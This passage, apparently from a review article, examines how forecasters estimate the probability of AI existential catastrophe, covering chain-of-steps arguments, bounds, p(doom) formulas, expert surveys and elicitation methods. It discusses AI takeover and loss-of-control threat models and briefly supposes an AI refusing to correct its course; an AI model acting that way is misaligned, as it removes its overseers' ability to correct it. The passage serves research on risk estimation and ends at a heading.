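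Each defence can also contain a survival chain. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that safety methods will sometimes fall behind new capabilities, even if they are usually ahead, and that over a long enough period these lapses will add up to a high probability of destruction. For oversight to work, humanity must get through every lapse. If there are 100 of them and each has a 99% chance of ending safely, the chance of surviving them all is only 37%. The result depends on how many lapses the forecaster imagines.

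### Upper and lower bounds

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on the survival-story method, Dung argues that the method tends to overestimate the risk because there may be defences that nobody has listed. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all with goals that conflict with ours, where none can take over because the others would stop it. This counts as oversight only in an odd sense, if at all, because humans have not detected and disabled anything.

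Adding "any other way to survive" would make the list complete, but Dung doesn't think that would help. Forecasters can only account for possibilities they have considered, so they can't judge a category without some idea of what is in it. People judging the fault tree for a car had the same trouble with "all other problems".

Arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, because they leave out other routes to catastrophe. Dung proposes using both kinds of argument. Carlsmith's six premises together amount to a catastrophe, but one could also happen without them, so the probability that all six are true is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe requires every listed defence to fail, but an unlisted one might still prevent it, so the probability that all the listed defences fail is an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at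 least one is wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound. They are willing to count a world of competing AI systems as a fifth survival story, although a preprint by Cappelen and colleagues classed a stable conflict between misaligned systems as a special case of oversight. Adding a fifth survival story with a 10% chance would lower the pessimist's 66% to 59%. They also give reasons to keep that chance small. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, and the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones around.

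They doubt that the overestimate is large, and say the method is fairly reliable "assuming you've correctly estimated each individual risk". Someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for a reason that isn't on the list, but probably won't. But people know this from seeing many friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

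The upper bound depends on the same assumption. Suppose each of the four defences has a 90% chance of failing, and an unlisted fifth has a 10% chance of saving humanity if all four fail. The true risk is then 0.9⁴ × 0.9, or 59%. A forecaster who dislikes extreme numbers might put each failure at 75%, which gives an upper bound of 0.75⁴, or 32%, just over half the true risk.

Comparing the two bounds may not reveal the mistake. The same forecaster would probably underrate the likely steps in a condition chain too, and might get a lower bound of 10%. A range of 10% to 32% looks sensible and contains no contradiction, but the right answer is above it. Both bounds come from multiplying the probabilities of steps towards catastrophe, so a forecaster who is reluctant to call any step nearly certain will set both too low.

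The lower bound can also fail. A forecaster who gives a few percent to steps that deserve a probability near zero will get a product that is too high, and it may exceed the true risk. The superforecasters gave disempowerment 5% and Thorstad gave it 0.5%. If Thorstad is right, that one step makes the superforecasters' result ten times too high.

Dung hopes that considering many more scenarios will bring the two bounds closer together. But they may also converge because the forecaster overrates each item listed. Suppose a forecaster starts with four defences that each have an 80% chance of failing, for an upper bound of 41%, and then thinks of five minor ones. Each has a 2% chance of working, which should lower the bound to 37%. If the forecaster gives each one 10% just because it is on the list, the bound falls to 24%. If the forecaster also adds up ten small routes to catastrophe and overrates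 each one, the lower bound rises from 10% to 30%, which is above the upper bound. Dung's test would correctly show that something is wrong, but thinking of more scenarios would make the error worse.

### When survival needs everything to go right

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to the direction of the chain in his own review. He thought an argument for survival should have to list everything that must go right. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity could fail even if aligning AI were not especially hard. He also doubted that there would be a wide range of capability in which an AI could do enormous damage but people could still correct it. Carlsmith's chain includes a stage at which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage and people might still step in, and on Soares's view that stage could be very short or never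 happen.

Soares gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to a version of the alignment premise, and 95% to everything after that, for an overall probability of over 77%. He merged the later steps into one, which avoided discounting for each separately.

Lifland made a related objection. He wanted forecasters to identify stable positions that humanity could reach and in which catastrophe would be extremely unlikely, then estimate the chance of reaching one. For instance, the major AI companies might slow down while people use weaker systems they trust to detect dangerous ones. He compared this approach to a strategy board game, where players think about which positions would put them well on the way to winning.

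He thought Carlsmith's framing made people underestimate the effect of having many developers. It leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when survival depends on nobody ever deploying one that does. Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of building only safe systems. A reader who pictures a typical developer will think of a 5% risk, but if the developers' failures are independent, the chance that at least one builds an unsafe system is about 40%. When it is hard to stop every new developer, some of Carlsmith's premises may warrant probabilities close to 100%, which people hesitate to give.

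Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future is too broad a question, because it also covers people misusing well-behaved AI, mediocre futures without an obvious disaster, and catastrophes unrelated to AI. He agreed that reaching a state in which nobody deploys a disempowering system is important, and that he could have said more about it. Lifland accepted that risks from other sources did not belong in the estimate, but maintained that even a forecast of obvious catastrophes needs some account of which states are stable.

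Despite that criticism, Lifland got his own 30% estimate by multiplying his probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. He put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%.

The disagreement is partly about what happens when nobody does anything special. In a condition chain, humanity survives if any one of the steps fails to happen. In a survival chain, it is destroyed if any one of them goes wrong. Neither is obviously the right starting point, and both can be partly true. Suppose four defences stand between a dangerous AI and catastrophe, and each has a 50% chance of failing. One dangerous AI then brings a risk of 6.25%. If humanity faces ten such systems, one after another, and the defences succeed or fail independently each time, the risk is

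1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰ = 0.48

or 48%. More defences lower that number, and more dangerous systems raise it. If the same defences either stop all ten systems or stop none, the risk stays at 6.25%. So a forecaster needs to know how many separate chances there are for disaster, and whether surviving one is good evidence of surviving the next. Carlsmith's question about whether "some" deployed systems will seek power covers all the developers, but it leaves readers to do this calculation in their heads.

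Multiplying the probabilities of each requirement for survival is no less prone to error than the other methods, but reluctance to say 99% raises the resulting estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it. Someone who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's premises and 60% from a survival chain has found a conflict that Dung's two bounds could easily fail to reveal.

### Adding up several routes

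Some models combine multiplication with addition. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events in its route: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI whose goals start out aligned can't correct them later (p₄). An AI of the last kind might refuse to change course after its own success had begun to poison the environment. Adding the two routes gives

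p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With every probability at 50%, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Four probabilities of 50% give about 6% in Cappelen and his co-authors' model, where each is the chance that a defence works, and about 94% in a survival chain of four steps.

Rewriting the formula shows why the result falls in between:

p(doom) = p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

The first two factors are a condition chain, since doom in this model requires the AI to arrive and take over. The part in brackets is a survival chain, because after a takeover humanity survives only if the AI's goals are right at the start and also correctable. Adding a condition before the takeover would lower the estimate of doom, while adding a requirement for survival afterwards would raise it.

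Growiec and Prettner choose values that roughly reproduce several well-known people's overall estimates, but they say these are only illustrations and that they know of no expert who has given all four. Quite different views can lead to similar totals. A forecaster who sets every value at 50% gets 19%. Another, who is certain that such AI will arrive, gets 20% by assuming a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of initial misalignment and a 50% chance that an aligned AI can't correct itself. The first forecaster might change their mind if AI progress stalled, but the second already takes the AI's arrival for granted, so their estimate depends mainly on whether people keep control of it. The model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so Growiec and Prettner say the total risk is higher.

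Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for what a chain would leave out. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and E any of the three existential outcomes they distinguish. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

The last term covers cases such as a gradual loss of human influence without a catastrophe. They give no numbers, but suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the chance that it leads to an existential outcome at 20%. That route contributes 2%. Adding a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe brings the total to 5%, most of which lies outside the chain. A forecaster who stops at 2% has in effect given the last term a probability of zero, perhaps without considering it.

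Dung's warning about catch-all categories applies less strongly here, because the extra term includes at least one definite scenario. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises is harder to judge. He called it "especially unprincipled", yet it would raise his 5% by a fifth to two-fifths. Lifland's estimate for all existential catastrophes involving AI was 5–10 percentage points above his 30%, and it covered cases that Carlsmith had deliberately excluded, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose.

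## What experiments and surveys on AI risk have measured

Most of the evidence on how stories, lists and chains of steps affect probability estimates comes from questions about bank tellers, diseases and baseball teams. A few studies have asked the public, AI researchers and forecasters about AI catastrophe, varying what people read, how the question was worded or how long they argued.

### Arguments, a public talk and a vivid reading

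*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. One argument was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

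Overall, the estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. In the largest poll, 65% of people repeated their first number, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the arguments other than the control. If people who changed their number had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large between the two groups would still appear about 6% of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all.

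People also found the music argument more compelling than most of the real ones, though it was among the worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about human activity getting out of control, such as through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. The appeal to expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. It included experts' estimate of around 5% for human extinction, and one reader suggested that people who had started higher moved towards that number.

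Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments alongside every argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In two later polls without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Comparing different polls is rough, but chance alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7. For the baseball fans, a plausible rival story roughly cancelled the first one, but here reading an argument with its counterarguments tended to leave people less worried than before. Presenting both sides may therefore introduce a bias, depending on which side is more persuasive or comes last.

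The answer format also affected estimates. People who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave substantially lower first estimates than people who used a text box or a slider. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thought the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Partition dependence would have the same effect, since those buttons divided the low end of the scale into several categories. People using sliders changed their answers most often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice, so some of them may not have changed their minds.

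A longer presentation produced a larger shift. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their answers and 6 lowering them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people had already heard about the subject:

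| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt the occasion called for it, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also a co-author of the study. People chose from seven ranges, so even a small change of mind counted as 20 points if it moved someone up one range in the middle of the scale. The expert row depends on two people who lowered their answers.

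Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who changed them. Kestin and Soares took this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. But people also become more confident in an outcome after merely imagining or explaining it, so the added confidence could reflect either learning or distortion. The larger shifts among newcomers are also ambiguous, because newcomers had the most to learn but may also have been the easiest to sway with a good story.

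The closest thing to a randomized test of vividness is Field's study, in which 111 AI experts each read one of four passages. One was an emotionally vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were a summary of the dangers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, and a baseline news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

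Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The passages differed in author, subject and argument as well as vividness. Field also measured agreement with statements instead of asking for probabilities. Someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 6% can still agree just as strongly that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

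### The wording of surveys of AI researchers

The largest test of wording comes from the survey that produced the researchers' 5% median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Nearly all also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

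| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice as high. The phrase "inability to control" supplies a cause, as the invasion of Poland did in the Istanbul experiment, and may bring to mind a clearer picture than "future AI advances".

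But the medians exaggerate the difference. Many researchers answered in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median is 10% if 51% of a group answers 10% or more, but drops to the next popular answer, such as 5%, if only 47% does. A four-point gap between groups of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, which strengthens the case a little, but only 149 people answered one question and 162 the other. The result suggests that naming a cause raises estimates of AI risk, but doesn't support the claim that it doubles them.

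The mean estimate for the worst category in the five-category question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the plain question about AI advances. Two features of the five-category question should have made its estimate higher. It asked researchers to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything will exist, and its worst category could include outcomes other than extinction. Partition dependence could explain the lower mean, since an equal share is 20% with five categories and 50% with a yes-or-no question. Dividing 100% among the categories also forces people to consider good outcomes, as a list of ways to survive would. However, both medians were 5%, so the gap between the means may come from a few very high answers. Because the same researchers answered the five-category question and one of the other three, comparing each person's two answers would be a stronger test than comparing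 averages.

The public gave far lower answers in the "1 in X" format, which suggests that researchers might also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that somebody who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. These arguments address rounding better than random error, which could pull even considered answers towards the middle of the scale.

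People who had thought about the subject little or not at all also gave a median of 5%. If years of reading takeover stories had produced the researchers' concern, this group should have given lower numbers. But 5% is a convenient answer for anyone who thinks a risk is small but worth mentioning, so the two groups could hold different views despite having the same median.

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and few people dropped out after starting, which limits how far worried researchers could have skewed the results. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents gave refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment.

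Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would surpass people. Researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers or, in another version of the question, when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. In forecasts made in 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

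Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have reminded them how many things full automation requires. If so, listing requirements led people to give later dates, much as listing steps can lower a chain estimate. The survey can't separate this effect from those of the other differences between the questions.

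In another comparison, the two versions of the question differed less. Some researchers gave the probability that machines would be able to do all tasks by certain years, and others gave the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

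These differences affect the estimate for any chain of steps that begins with the arrival of advanced AI. If the deadline is 2070, as in Carlsmith's argument, the probability of the first step is above 50% under the "all tasks" forecast and below 50% under the "all occupations" forecast. The probabilities of the later steps might be the same under both.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. DismalScientist (2024), in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, set up a prediction market on its result and was still waiting for the result to be published in March 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This finding measures policy preferences,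 which can differ among people with the same estimate of the risk.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, originally reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario and a 23% chance to the rapid one, in which AI writes prizewinning novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

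Critics objected to the three categories. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. People who expected less progress than this still had to choose one of the three. Calling the scenario "slow" might also lead people to think they should expect at least that much progress. Partition dependence predicts that having three categories would pull answers towards 33% each, and that adding a fourth for even slower progress would lower the share given to rapid progress. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving different people different sets of scenarios.

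One of the institute's researchers replied that the question asked which scenario matched reality best, so the slowest and fastest scenarios also covered anything slower or faster. The panel's other questions covered a wider range, and adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some panelists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI progress since then has made that scenario's programming standard look less ambitious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an Anthropic model achieved an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours.

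A second criticism led to a correction. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability P. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, they expect 10% of the panel to choose it anyway. The share they should predict is then

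0.9P + 0.1 × (1 − P) = 0.8P + 0.1

An expert who believes that rapid progress has a 16% chance should answer 23%. Costello and Watts's formula for random error gives the same figure with an error rate of 0.1, but here the expert has made no mistake, because the question asks for something other than a probability.

The institute changed its report and announcement to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design by arguing that researchers will be able to score the answers in 2030, when a direct question about the pace of progress might have no agreed answer. Readers still can't tell from the corrected report what the experts believed, because at least one respondent read the question as asking for a probability, and others may have too.

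The error may have little effect on estimates of catastrophe. The expert panel's median estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If the 2% estimate applies to every future without rapid progress, the overall risk is 3.8% with a 23% chance of rapid progress and 3.3% with a 16% chance.

The institute's researcher said that the panel's surveys would include tests of wording and answer format, with results to follow, but none appear to be public yet. The panel has, however, been asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one level. The average rose by only 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among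 superforecasters. Some of the individual changes must reflect real news about AI, but random error would also produce changes in both directions.

### Eight weeks of argument

A long discussion with opponents might correct estimates that a one-sided story had inflated or a badly conditioned chain of steps had lowered. A Forecasting Research Institute project gave this a better chance than most debates do. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

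The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the project's arguments.

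Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The first step in a typical chain doesn't explain it either, because both groups thought AI would very probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

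The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. One reader of the results suspected that this difference came from the subject, because sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened, while people who expect one have to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another thought this didn't excuse relying on long, complicated arguments about the future, since they are usually wrong.

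A third reader pointed out that the concerned group began its summary of its own position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". This is the survival chain Soares wanted, and the sceptics left it out of their summary of the concerned group's view. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups still started from different assumptions.

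The project does not show that either group was free of distortion. The institute did not assign participants particular stories to read or chains of steps to use, and it chose them because they disagreed strongly. People who had held their views for years may also have been too settled to change them in eight weeks. The result is evidence that discussion alone will not bring estimates together, but it is not evidence against procedures that also change how people form their estimates.

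### The missing experiments

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to more or less vivid versions of the same AI takeover story and then asked them for the probability of catastrophe. None seems to have randomly varied the number of steps in an estimate of AI risk either. Field's study comes closest to isolating the effect of vividness, and Bates's comparison of people's direct estimates with the product of their estimates for each step comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of steps, but neither does so.

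Two experiments on risks other than AI show that it is practical to study the effects of stories in a randomized experiment. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives. Others read a story by an expert or wrote about something unrelated. The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

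| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for action, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for action, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

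The personal stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but changed views about what to do much more for one risk than the other. The effect on closeness was stronger among people who knew less about the subject, as was the effect on estimates at the Harvard event. Neither outcome shows whether people thought the risks were more likely, because a person can feel that a satellite attack would matter to them, and want more money spent on preventing it, without thinking it any more likely. A study of AI stories would therefore have to measure probability estimates separately from worry.

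Without such studies, nobody can say how many percentage points vivid stories add to a typical AI risk estimate, or whether they affect experts less than newcomers. It is also unknown whether splitting three steps into nine would lower a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe by a tenth, by nine-tenths, or not at all. Any correction factor taken from the Istanbul or baseball-fan results would be a guess. The order in which people read a story and a chain of steps could matter too. A forecaster who has just read a takeover story may give every later step a higher probability, and the two distortions would then partly cancel.

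## Elicitation methods and the evidence for them

Researchers have no reliable correction factor for the distortions caused by narrative detail or step-by-step decomposition, but they can try to prevent them through better elicitation, which means getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. They can change the question, train the forecasters, build a model from smaller judgments, correct the answers afterwards or change what they reward. Most tests of these methods have used ordinary or short-range questions, and a method that counters one distortion can make another worse.

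### Wording the question

A question can ask for the probability that an event will happen alongside the probability that it won't. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe 15% then also has to write down 85% for no catastrophe, and may notice that they have been thinking about only one of the two. Just checking that the estimates add up to 100% will catch few mistakes, since the medical students' estimates of a heart patient's chances of living and dying already came to about that. Naming exactly two outcomes could also pull answers towards 50% each.

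Listing only ways that catastrophe could happen raises estimates of its probability. Listing ways to survive in similar detail, with an "anything else" item on each side, should offset this. But four items on each side still suggest a 50% chance of catastrophe, as a plain yes-or-no question does. People also tend to underrate "anything else", as they did when judging why a car wouldn't start, so the lists balance only if they are about equally complete.

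Researchers can measure the pull of equal shares by varying how a question divides up the possibilities. Suppose one random group divides 100% among one kind of catastrophe and four kinds of survival, and gives catastrophe 8%. Another group sees three kinds of catastrophe and two kinds of survival, and gives catastrophe a total of 16%. The equal share for catastrophe rose by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%, and the estimate rose by 8. In the earlier formula for partition dependence, the weight on equal shares is therefore 8/40, or 0.2, and the considered view is

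(0.08 − 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.05

or 5%.

This calculation attributes the whole difference to the number of categories. If the longer list reminded people of a danger they had forgotten, some of the increase was justified, and the correction also removes that part. To test this, a third group could read about the three kinds of catastrophe and then answer the question that has only one catastrophe category. If their estimate stayed near 8%, the reminder made little difference.

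### Expressing very small probabilities

A scale marked in percentages puts everything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion at the very bottom. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to every tenfold change, so 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally far apart. Forecasters whose estimates are near zero can therefore err downwards as well as upwards. But they can still drift towards the middle of the scale. If it runs from 1 in 10 million to certainty, the midpoint is about 1 in 3,000, and people who drift towards it will understate a risk they would otherwise have put at 5%.

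Comparison events, such as dying from lightning, help people understand small probabilities, but people may also take them as hints about what to answer, as the public may have done in the "1 in X" survey. Researchers could test for this by giving one group mostly common events and another mostly rare ones, then comparing the groups' answers.

In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues suggest giving forecasters fixed probabilities, such as 50%, 1% and 0.1%, and asking for the death toll that matches each. A forecaster might answer that AI has a 1% chance of killing more than 100 million people and a 0.1% chance of killing more than 2 billion. This avoids preset ranges, which can make some answers look more acceptable than others. Forecasters still need a feel for what 0.1% means, so the proposal includes practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated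 worlds.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, and runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If an unlikely event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 1.96 and someone who gave it 0.01% scores 2.00, which is barely worse. An alternative, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same two people would score −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who said 0% would score minus infinity. This gives forecasters a reason to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, but only for events whose outcome somebody will observe.

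### Training forecasters

Forecasters can guard against a persuasive story by starting from a reference class, a set of similar cases in which they can count how often an outcome occurred. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the mistaken American belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 4% of countries had nuclear weapons and about 13% had weapons of mass destruction of some kind, while the share in the Middle East was about 17%. All of these figures are far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports, though none is conclusive.

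The choice of reference class can largely determine an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. No past technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a tiny probability, although if one had, nobody would be alive to observe it. Someone who compares AI to a more capable species arriving in a new habitat will start with a much higher probability. Using a reference class can therefore make an estimate less dependent on a story but more dependent on who chose the class.

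The Good Judgment Project taught reference classes as part of a short training course. It competed in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training. Probability training covered reference classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and question their assumptions, while keeping the total probability of mutually exclusive outcomes from exceeding 100%.

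Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, with politics added | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, similar to year 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

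These are useful gains for less than an hour of training. The two kinds of training did equally well in this analysis, which covered people who had each answered more than 30 questions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) included more of the first year's participants and found that scenario training helped, but probability training helped more. Both analyses suggest that working with scenarios can make forecasts more accurate, whereas in Tetlock's earlier exercises, scenarios left experts with probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The rule about totals may explain the better result in the tournaments, though they didn't test it on its own.

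In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Their average error score was 0.17 when they ticked reference classes, compared with 0.37 when they ticked no principle. But this may simply be because people use reference classes when a question is easy and has an obvious precedent. Scores were worst when forecasters ticked reviews of past mistakes, probably because people review their mistakes after a forecast has gone wrong.

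It is unclear how much of this would carry over to AI catastrophe. Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters learned a lot in that time. Among untrained people working alone in the first year, the average score improved from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last. Training improved the first-week score only to 0.40 or 0.41. A forecast of AI catastrophe made decades ahead is comparable to a first-week forecast, because the forecaster has not yet had the chance to learn from later events.

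Training also made people less overconfident, which helps someone who is too sure of one story. But a forecaster who has learned to distrust answers like 95% may also assign too low a probability to the likely steps in a chain.

### Conditional trees

In a conditional tree, forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe both if an earlier event happens and if it does not. In an example from Karger and colleagues, the first question is whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, the second is whether the world economy is growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The probabilities in the example are illustrations from 2022, not forecasts.

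| AI passes the test | Fast growth | Chance of this branch | Chance of catastrophe in this branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% | 2.2% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% | 0.45% |
| Total | | 100% | | 7.4% |

A chain estimate that followed only the top row would give 4.5%. The tree includes the other routes too, and it handles random error better than a list of routes because it takes a weighted average instead of adding up the errors of many unlikely routes. With an error rate of 0.05 in the fourth column and correct branch probabilities, Costello and Watts's formula raises the total to 11.7%, the same as it predicts for a single question about the whole event.

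Karger and colleagues judge each question in a tree by an evidence ratio. The ratio is the difference between forecasters' average estimates of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't, divided by how much the forecasters disagree within each case. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 13.4% if AI passes the test and 1.4% if it doesn't. If forecasters' estimates have a standard deviation of six percentage points in each case, the ratio is 12/6, or 2. If the tree began instead with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, that question's ratio would be near zero.

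A high ratio shows that forecasters believe an event is informative, but they may all be wrong. A dramatic event that makes catastrophe easy to picture could get a high ratio for the same reason a vivid story gets a high probability.

### A network model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

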